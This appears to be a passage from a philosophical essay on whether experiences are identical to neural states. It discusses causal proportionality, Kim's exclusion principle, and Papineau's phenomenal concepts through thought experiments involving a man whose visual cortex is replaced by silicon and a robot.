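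Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*. He imagines two systems that both learn flexibly, use language, cooperate with others and give up short-term gains for distant goals, but only one is conscious. He argues that anyone who thinks a difference in material could explain this has to deny that consciousness plays an important part in cognition.

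An identity theorist cannot simply accept the charge, because one of the main arguments for her theory relies on experiences having effects. Closer To Truth's *Papineau's Mind-Brain Identity* sets out Papineau's version of this argument.

1. Experiences have physical effects. Pain makes people wince, complain and pull their hands away.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. If experiences were not physical, all these effects would have two separate sufficient causes, which is hard to believe.
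4. So experiences are physical.

The second premise has historical support. Physiologists once explained bodily movement by vital and mental forces, but during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries they found that they didn't need these forces. Epiphenomenalism threatens the first premise, because the argument fails if experiences never make anybody say or do anything.

### A cause and its possible substitute

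Her simplest answer is that N does cause Dave's words, through a chain of events running from the activity in his visual cortex to the movements of his mouth. S could have produced the same words, but N still caused them, just as a brick can break a window that a hammer would also have broken. The critic cannot reply that N caused the words while the experience contributed nothing, because on this theory the experience is N.

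That is a good answer to the charge as it stands, but the critic can restate the charge in terms of properties. A brick breaks a window because it is hard and heavy, not because of its colour. Similarly, perhaps N caused Dave's words because of its pattern of causes and effects, which S shares, and not because it was neural. If so, a strict identity theorist has to accept that being an experience of bright red was also irrelevant to Dave's words, since on that view it is the same property as being neural activity of a certain kind.

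### Yablo's pigeon

A principle that the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 makes this objection more precise. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means that it should include everything that matters to the effect and nothing else. James Woodward retells Yablo's example in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021). A pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck at red things and nothing else, pecks at a scarlet target. It seems better to say that she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

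List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn this idea into a test. One property makes a difference to another if, across all relevantly similar situations, the second is present whenever the first is present and absent whenever the first is absent. Suppose a drug cures people at any dose of 150 milligrams or more but at no lower dose, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150. "At least 150 milligrams" passes the test as the cause of his recovery. "More than 50 milligrams" is too broad, because 100 would not have cured him, and "exactly 150 milligrams" is too narrow, because 200 would have cured him too.

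The critic can now argue that N is like the exact dose. If S replaced N, Dave would still say "I see bright red," so the role that both fill passes the test but N does not. List and Menzies describe such cases as "downwards exclusion", in which a higher-level property is the cause and the lower-level property that realizes it is not. If they are right about Dave's words, the functionalist has found the cause of those words, and the identity theorist has identified experience with a detail that makes no difference to them.

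An example from List and Menzies shows how an identity theorist can begin to reply. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded from neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. Their program could tell which of eight targets a monkey would reach for 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of spikes produce the same average. List and Menzies conclude that the monkey's intention caused the reach, and that the exact sequence of spikes did not. But an average firing rate is also a neural property. The example therefore counts against identifying an intention with one exact sequence of spikes, but not against identifying it with a broader kind of neural activity, and an identity theorist should choose N to be a kind about that broad.

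With N chosen this way, the test's result depends on which situations are relevantly similar. Suppose somebody asks Dave what colour he sees.

| Proposed cause | Situations compared | "Bright red" whenever it is present? | Some other answer whenever it is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Dave looks at shirts of various colours | Yes | Yes |
| N | The same, but sometimes Dave has chips | Yes | No |
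| The role that N and S share | Either set | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, both N and the role pass. List and Menzies prove that a property and its realizer can both make the difference. The realizer fails to make the difference only if, in some of the most similar situations without it, something else fills the role and the effect still occurs. This is a natural assumption about Sophie's target, which would probably have been another shade of red if it had not been scarlet. It is not natural for Dave, because if his neurons had not been doing N, he would most likely have been looking at a yellow shirt. No surgeon has ever replaced anybody's visual cortex with chips.

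The critic might make the chips a closer possibility by giving Dave the backup circuit from the dancing qualia argument, set to take over if the neural one falters. N then fails the test, because S would cause the report if N were absent. But Dave's neurons are working exactly as before, and it is hard to believe that installing something with no effect on his brain could stop them from causing what he says.

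The same thing happens in a hospital with a backup generator. If the mains failed, the generator would start and the lights would stay on, so the mains fails the test even though it is powering the lights. List and Menzies could reply that what makes the difference is having electricity from some source or other, which is the right thing to know if you want to keep the lights on. But there is also a fact about which supply the lights are using, and the identity theorist can say that N produces Dave's words in the same sense that the mains powers the lights.

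She can also accept that N is the less proportional cause and still hold that it is a cause. Woodward discusses an objection by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. Suppose one quantity depends on another, and the values 3 and 22 both lead to 6. If the value is 3, its being 3 seems to have caused the result, although 22 would have done so too. Woodward agrees, and he treats the proportionality of causal claims as a matter of degree. On his view, the claim that the scarlet made Sophie peck is true but omits that she would also have pecked at other reds. Similarly, "N caused Dave's words" would be true, although it omits that S would have caused them too.

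These replies are enough to show that N is a cause of what Dave says. But an explanation of why Dave, Joe and Robot all say the same thing should still cite the role, since all three share it. N is the more proportional cause of effects that chips would not have, such as the extra blood flow that brain scanners detect when neurons are active, but few people would think these effects show that experience matters. Discussing Block's proposal about mechanisms, SelfAwarePatterns asks what crucial problem such a mechanism would solve and how we would know we had found it. If the chips are perfect, nothing anyone says about experience will need an explanation that only neurons can provide.

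### Whose experience is idle

Jaegwon Kim used a different principle to argue that roles are causally idle. According to his exclusion principle, if a property is sufficient to cause an effect, no distinct property that depends on it also causes that effect. N is sufficient for Dave's words, and in Dave the role depends on N, so the role does not cause them. This conclusion would help an identity theorist. List and Menzies object that being sufficient for something is not the same as causing it. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is sure not to become pregnant, but not because of the pill. Kim answers that by causation he means production, the way one event brings about another, and they complain that he never explains what production is. An identity theorist who relies on the example of the hospital generator also needs to explain this.

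In "Do Causal Powers Drain Away?" (2003), Block argues that Kim's principle would prove too much. If physics had no bottom level and lower levels always took over the causal powers of higher ones, those powers would drain away forever and nothing would cause anything. Holubenko, in an article on Block's objections to Kim, concludes that none of them succeeds. But the worry should trouble an identity theorist who hopes Kim's principle will rule out roles as causes. Neurons consist of molecules, so the principle may also favour molecules over neurons.

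According to Braddock's *Against Chalmers' Epiphenomenalism*, Block also argued in 1995 that many arguments for the effects of experience are fallacious, because their evidence shows only that access to information has effects. People with blindsight, for example, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can often guess what is there. They don't reach for a glass of water in that area without prompting. Their lack of visual experience there could explain this, but their lack of ordinary access to the information could explain it equally well. Block did not conclude that experience has no effects, and four years earlier he had published a commentary called "Evidence against Epiphenomenalism". Similarly, when Dave says "I see bright red", we learn that information about the shirt has reached the parts of his brain that control speech, and we would learn the same from Robot.

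Chalmers cannot fairly press the charge that experience is idle. According to Braddock, Chalmers argued in 1996 that the direct availability of information for controlling our behavior produces that behavior. Chalmers thinks that experience accompanies this availability by natural law but is not identical with it. So unless he adds something to his view, it too implies that experience does not cause Dave's words and is idle in Dave, Joe and Robot alike. He has considered additions, such as the idea that experience belongs to the inner nature of the things that physics describes from outside.

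A functionalist who identifies experience with the role can press the charge against both the identity theorist and Chalmers. The identity theorist does better than Chalmers on causation but worse on reliability. She can say that Dave's experience causes his report, but she has to add that other beings would give the same report without the experience. Chalmers can't say that experience causes the report unless he supplements his view, but he can say that no system organized like Dave ever gives it falsely.

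### What Joe's "this" refers to

Joe's sentence is false only if it is about an experience he isn't having. Block's suggestion that phenomenal concepts contain a sample of the experience they are about already cast doubt on whether it is. Papineau has worked out such an account in more detail. He is a physicalist about conscious properties but, in his words, "a sort of dualist" about the concepts we use to think of them. We can think of pain as the firing of certain neurons, or in a way that only people who have felt it can.

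Papineau compared this second way of thinking to quotation. Just as we can name a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks, we can think about an experience by thinking "that experience: ___" and filling the gap with the experience, or with a version of it that we call up in imagination. If Joe looks at the red shirt and thinks that he is having that experience, his own present state fills the gap, so he cannot be wrong. The same is true of Dave and, if it has thoughts of this kind, of Robot.

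Papineau's later paper *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* replaced this model. If you see a bird in your garden and remember how it looked, you have a stored sensory pattern that lets you recognize the bird and collect information about it. If you see that it has a missing claw and expect to find the claw missing next time, you are thinking about that one bird. If you expect other birds like it to eat the same seeds, you are thinking about the species. You can also use the same pattern to think about your experience of seeing the bird, for example when you notice that the experience stops when you shut your eyes and becomes fuzzy when you are tired. The concept's reference depends on what the concept is for, and is normally whatever gave rise to it. Thinking with the concept still involves having the experience or imagining it.

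Papineau applies this to beings made of silicon, supposing for the sake of argument that consciousness requires our carbon-based chemistry. The silicon beings would then lack conscious states, but they would have states of their own, which he calls "schmonscious", and their concepts would refer to these. A silicon philosopher could point out that humans lack schmonsciousness, just as we could point out that she lacks consciousness. So if Robot attends to its own state and thinks "I am having this", its thought is about S, and it is true.

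Joe's position is more complicated because he formed his concept of the experience when he still had all his neurons, so the concept referred to N. If he looks at a red shirt the day after surgeons have replaced his visual cortex and thinks "there is that experience again", his thought is false, because S is not N. But Papineau allows that a concept can change what it refers to if something new regularly triggers it and information about the new thing comes to outweigh information about the old. Suppose a lookalike replaces the bird in your garden. At first, when you think "that bird is back", you are wrong. After ten years of watching the lookalike, you are thinking about the lookalike. By the same reasoning, ordinary life with S will eventually make Joe's thought true.

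The bird example also lets an identity theorist answer Tye's puzzle about how a patient's concept of pain could change during the surgery, because what a concept is about can change without anyone noticing.

### Whether this removes Joe's error

How much of Joe's error disappears depends on what he is thinking.

| Joe's thought | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "I am having this" | Yes, on either of Papineau's models, if "this" is whatever state he is in now |
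| "This shade differs from that one" | Yes, if the thought is about his silicon states; no, if it is about faded experiences that are alike |
| "This is just what I saw before the surgery" | No |
| "I am having the same experience as Dave" | No |

If Joe's thoughts are about his silicon states, Chalmers can no longer object that Joe claims to experience more shades than he does. Those states differ from one another just as the corresponding states in Dave do, and Joe's judgments change whenever one of his states changes.

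An identity theorist can say this only if she denies that Joe has a tepid pink experience. If he does have one, and his concept refers to it, his claims about the different shades are false and he is as mistaken as ever. She has to say that S has replaced N, with no paler experience in between. She can accept that, but it means that Joe's experience has not faded. He has lost one kind of state and gained another, which he uses in the same way.

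Joe's headache makes it easier to judge whether this is an improvement. The surgeons have replaced all the neurons whose activity used to be his pain, and he tells a nurse that his head is agony. He is right that he is in the state he now thinks of as "this". But if the nurse is a strict identity theorist, she believes he is not in pain, and his being right about "this" gives her no reason to fetch morphine. On Papineau's account, Joe makes one error instead of many, because his only mistake is to take these states for experiences like everyone else's. This answers Chalmers's complaint that Joe is out of touch with himself, but it is a much weaker reply to someone who finds it incredible that a thinking man could believe he was in agony and feel no pain.

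An identity theorist can reply that this person is picturing the loss wrongly. If Dave's pain is just N, then Joe has lost only N, and he has failed to notice that one activity in his head has given way to another with the same effects. Papineau offers an explanation of why more seems to have been lost. Thinking of pain in the ordinary way calls up a faint copy of it, but thinking of neurons firing does not, so the thought about neurons seems to leave out the feeling even if it is about that very feeling. Closer To Truth reports Pär Sundström's objection that some other identities have the same asymmetry but don't strike anyone as doubtful. Papineau concedes that this is a good point but doubts that it is conclusive.

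### Whether there is an answer about Robot

Papineau only supposed that consciousness requires carbon. In the same paper he says he is inclined to identify conscious properties with functional ones, which would make Robot conscious. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* he argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether a silicon double is in pain, which was the point of his comparison with whale oil.

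Papineau's reason is that we formed our concept of pain from human cases, to keep track of a state that humans are sometimes in. In humans, a certain physical property and a certain structural property always occur together, so our past use of the concept doesn't settle which of them we have been tracking. Papineau says that even God could not tell whether the double is in pain, for roughly the same reason that God could not tell whether Papineau is bald.

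Papineau means that nothing settles whether Robot's condition is similar enough to ours to count as pain, or as consciousness. He does not think that being Robot is itself hazy, and says it definitely feels as it does, "however that is". People often reply that there is either something it is like to be Robot or nothing. Papineau lists cats, fish, slugs, plants, stones and silicon humanoids, and sees no reason to think that "like something to be" divides them sharply.

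According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block thinks we have no ground for a rational belief about whether the android Commander Data is conscious. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of Papineau's *Thinking about Consciousness*, quotes Papineau's view that materialists who believe such questions have definite answers are condemned to "perpetual ignorance" about which non-human beings are conscious.

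José Luis Bermúdez objects that Papineau can't hold both that pain is identical to a material property and that the concept of pain is vague, because if pain is a material property, there must be some property that it definitely is. Mole replies in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts* with the example of a brewery. Suppose a multinational takes over Jones's Brewery and moves production to another site. It may be unclear whether the new beer is still Jones's beer. If so, it was already unclear before the takeover exactly which property the phrase "Jones's beer" stood for, yet drinkers could point at a pint and truly say that it was Jones's beer. However we settle the unclear cases, the phrase stands for some property, so it is true that it stands for one, even though we can't truly say which.

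Mole's answer also bears on the dispute about causes. He says that causal claims that differ only in how precisely they specify their terms need not compete. If "bright red" does not definitely refer to either N or the role that N and S share, we can say that Dave's experience caused his words without choosing between the two, and Yablo's pigeon example does not count against that claim.

Papineau therefore cannot agree with strict identity theorists that Joe is wrong, because on his view Joe's claim to see bright red is neither definitely true nor definitely false. *Illusionism and a posteriori physicalism*, a later paper that Papineau co-wrote, describes disputes in which people agree about all the substantial facts and differ only over how to refine an unclear term. If the dispute about Robot is one of these, identity theorists and functionalists have been arguing about a word. Closer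 To Truth notes that if nothing fixes which property "pain" refers to, it is unclear how much is left of the claim that pain is a brain state. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument for vagueness fails.

### How Dave knows that he is not Joe

Most identity theorists think there is a definite difference between Dave and Joe, so they have to explain how Dave could know which of them he is. Dave and Joe make the same judgments with the same confidence, and neither can tell by looking harder at the shirt.

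Papineau's account of phenomenal concepts does not help Dave here. It may guarantee that he is right when he thinks "I am having this", but it would guarantee the same for Joe. Neither can tell from that thought whether "this" is N.

The better answer is that the fact Dave reports causes his report, because N makes him judge that he sees bright red, and N is the experience of bright red. The fuel gauge described earlier would read the same if somebody had filled the tank with water, but a driver whose tank holds petrol can still find out that she has petrol by looking at the gauge. She need not test the contents first, because people do not fill cars with water. If somebody in her town started doing so, the gauge would no longer be enough, even if her own tank was untouched. Similarly, Dave can trust his judgment that he sees bright red because nobody has ever had a silicon visual cortex.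 If surgeons began replacing people's neurons while they slept, he would need a brain scan before he could trust it.

Some philosophers will find this answer too easy. They think a person knows something only if he has evidence he would lack if he were wrong, and Joe's evidence seems as good to him as Dave's does to Dave. If the surgeons had operated on Joe in secret, he too would say that nobody had touched his brain. On the causal answer, Dave knows something he could not prove to a determined sceptic.

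Chalmers has a similar problem. He believes that in a world with different laws, a being without experience could make all the same judgments he does. He says he knows he is not such a being because he is directly acquainted with his experience, not because the experience causes his judgment. If that is a good answer, Dave can give it too, since he has the experience of bright red and Joe does not. But Chalmers only has to rule out a being that our laws forbid, whereas Joe is possible under those laws if the identity theorist is right. Dave therefore also needs to know something about whether surgeons have replaced his neurons with chips.

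Papineau also has to trust the reports that led neuroscientists to N, and he thinks he can. We have good evidence that experiences depend on physical states and that healthy people's brains are alike in the ways that matter, so we can expect red shirts to look the same to all of them. This reasoning does not assume that experience is neural, so it does not beg the question against the functionalist.

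Whether Dave can rely on other people's reports depends on how alike people's brains are. Papineau imagines a discovery that the neurons responsible for pain are arranged differently in men and women, though they carry out the same computation. Women could still trust one another's reports of pain but could not be sure that men were talking about the same thing. The more narrowly an identity theorist defines N, the more of Dave's neighbours might turn out to lack it, and the less reason he has to think that the shirt looks to them as it does to him. If she identifies the experience with a kind of activity that occurs in all healthy human brains, Dave can believe the fans around him when they say they see bright red.
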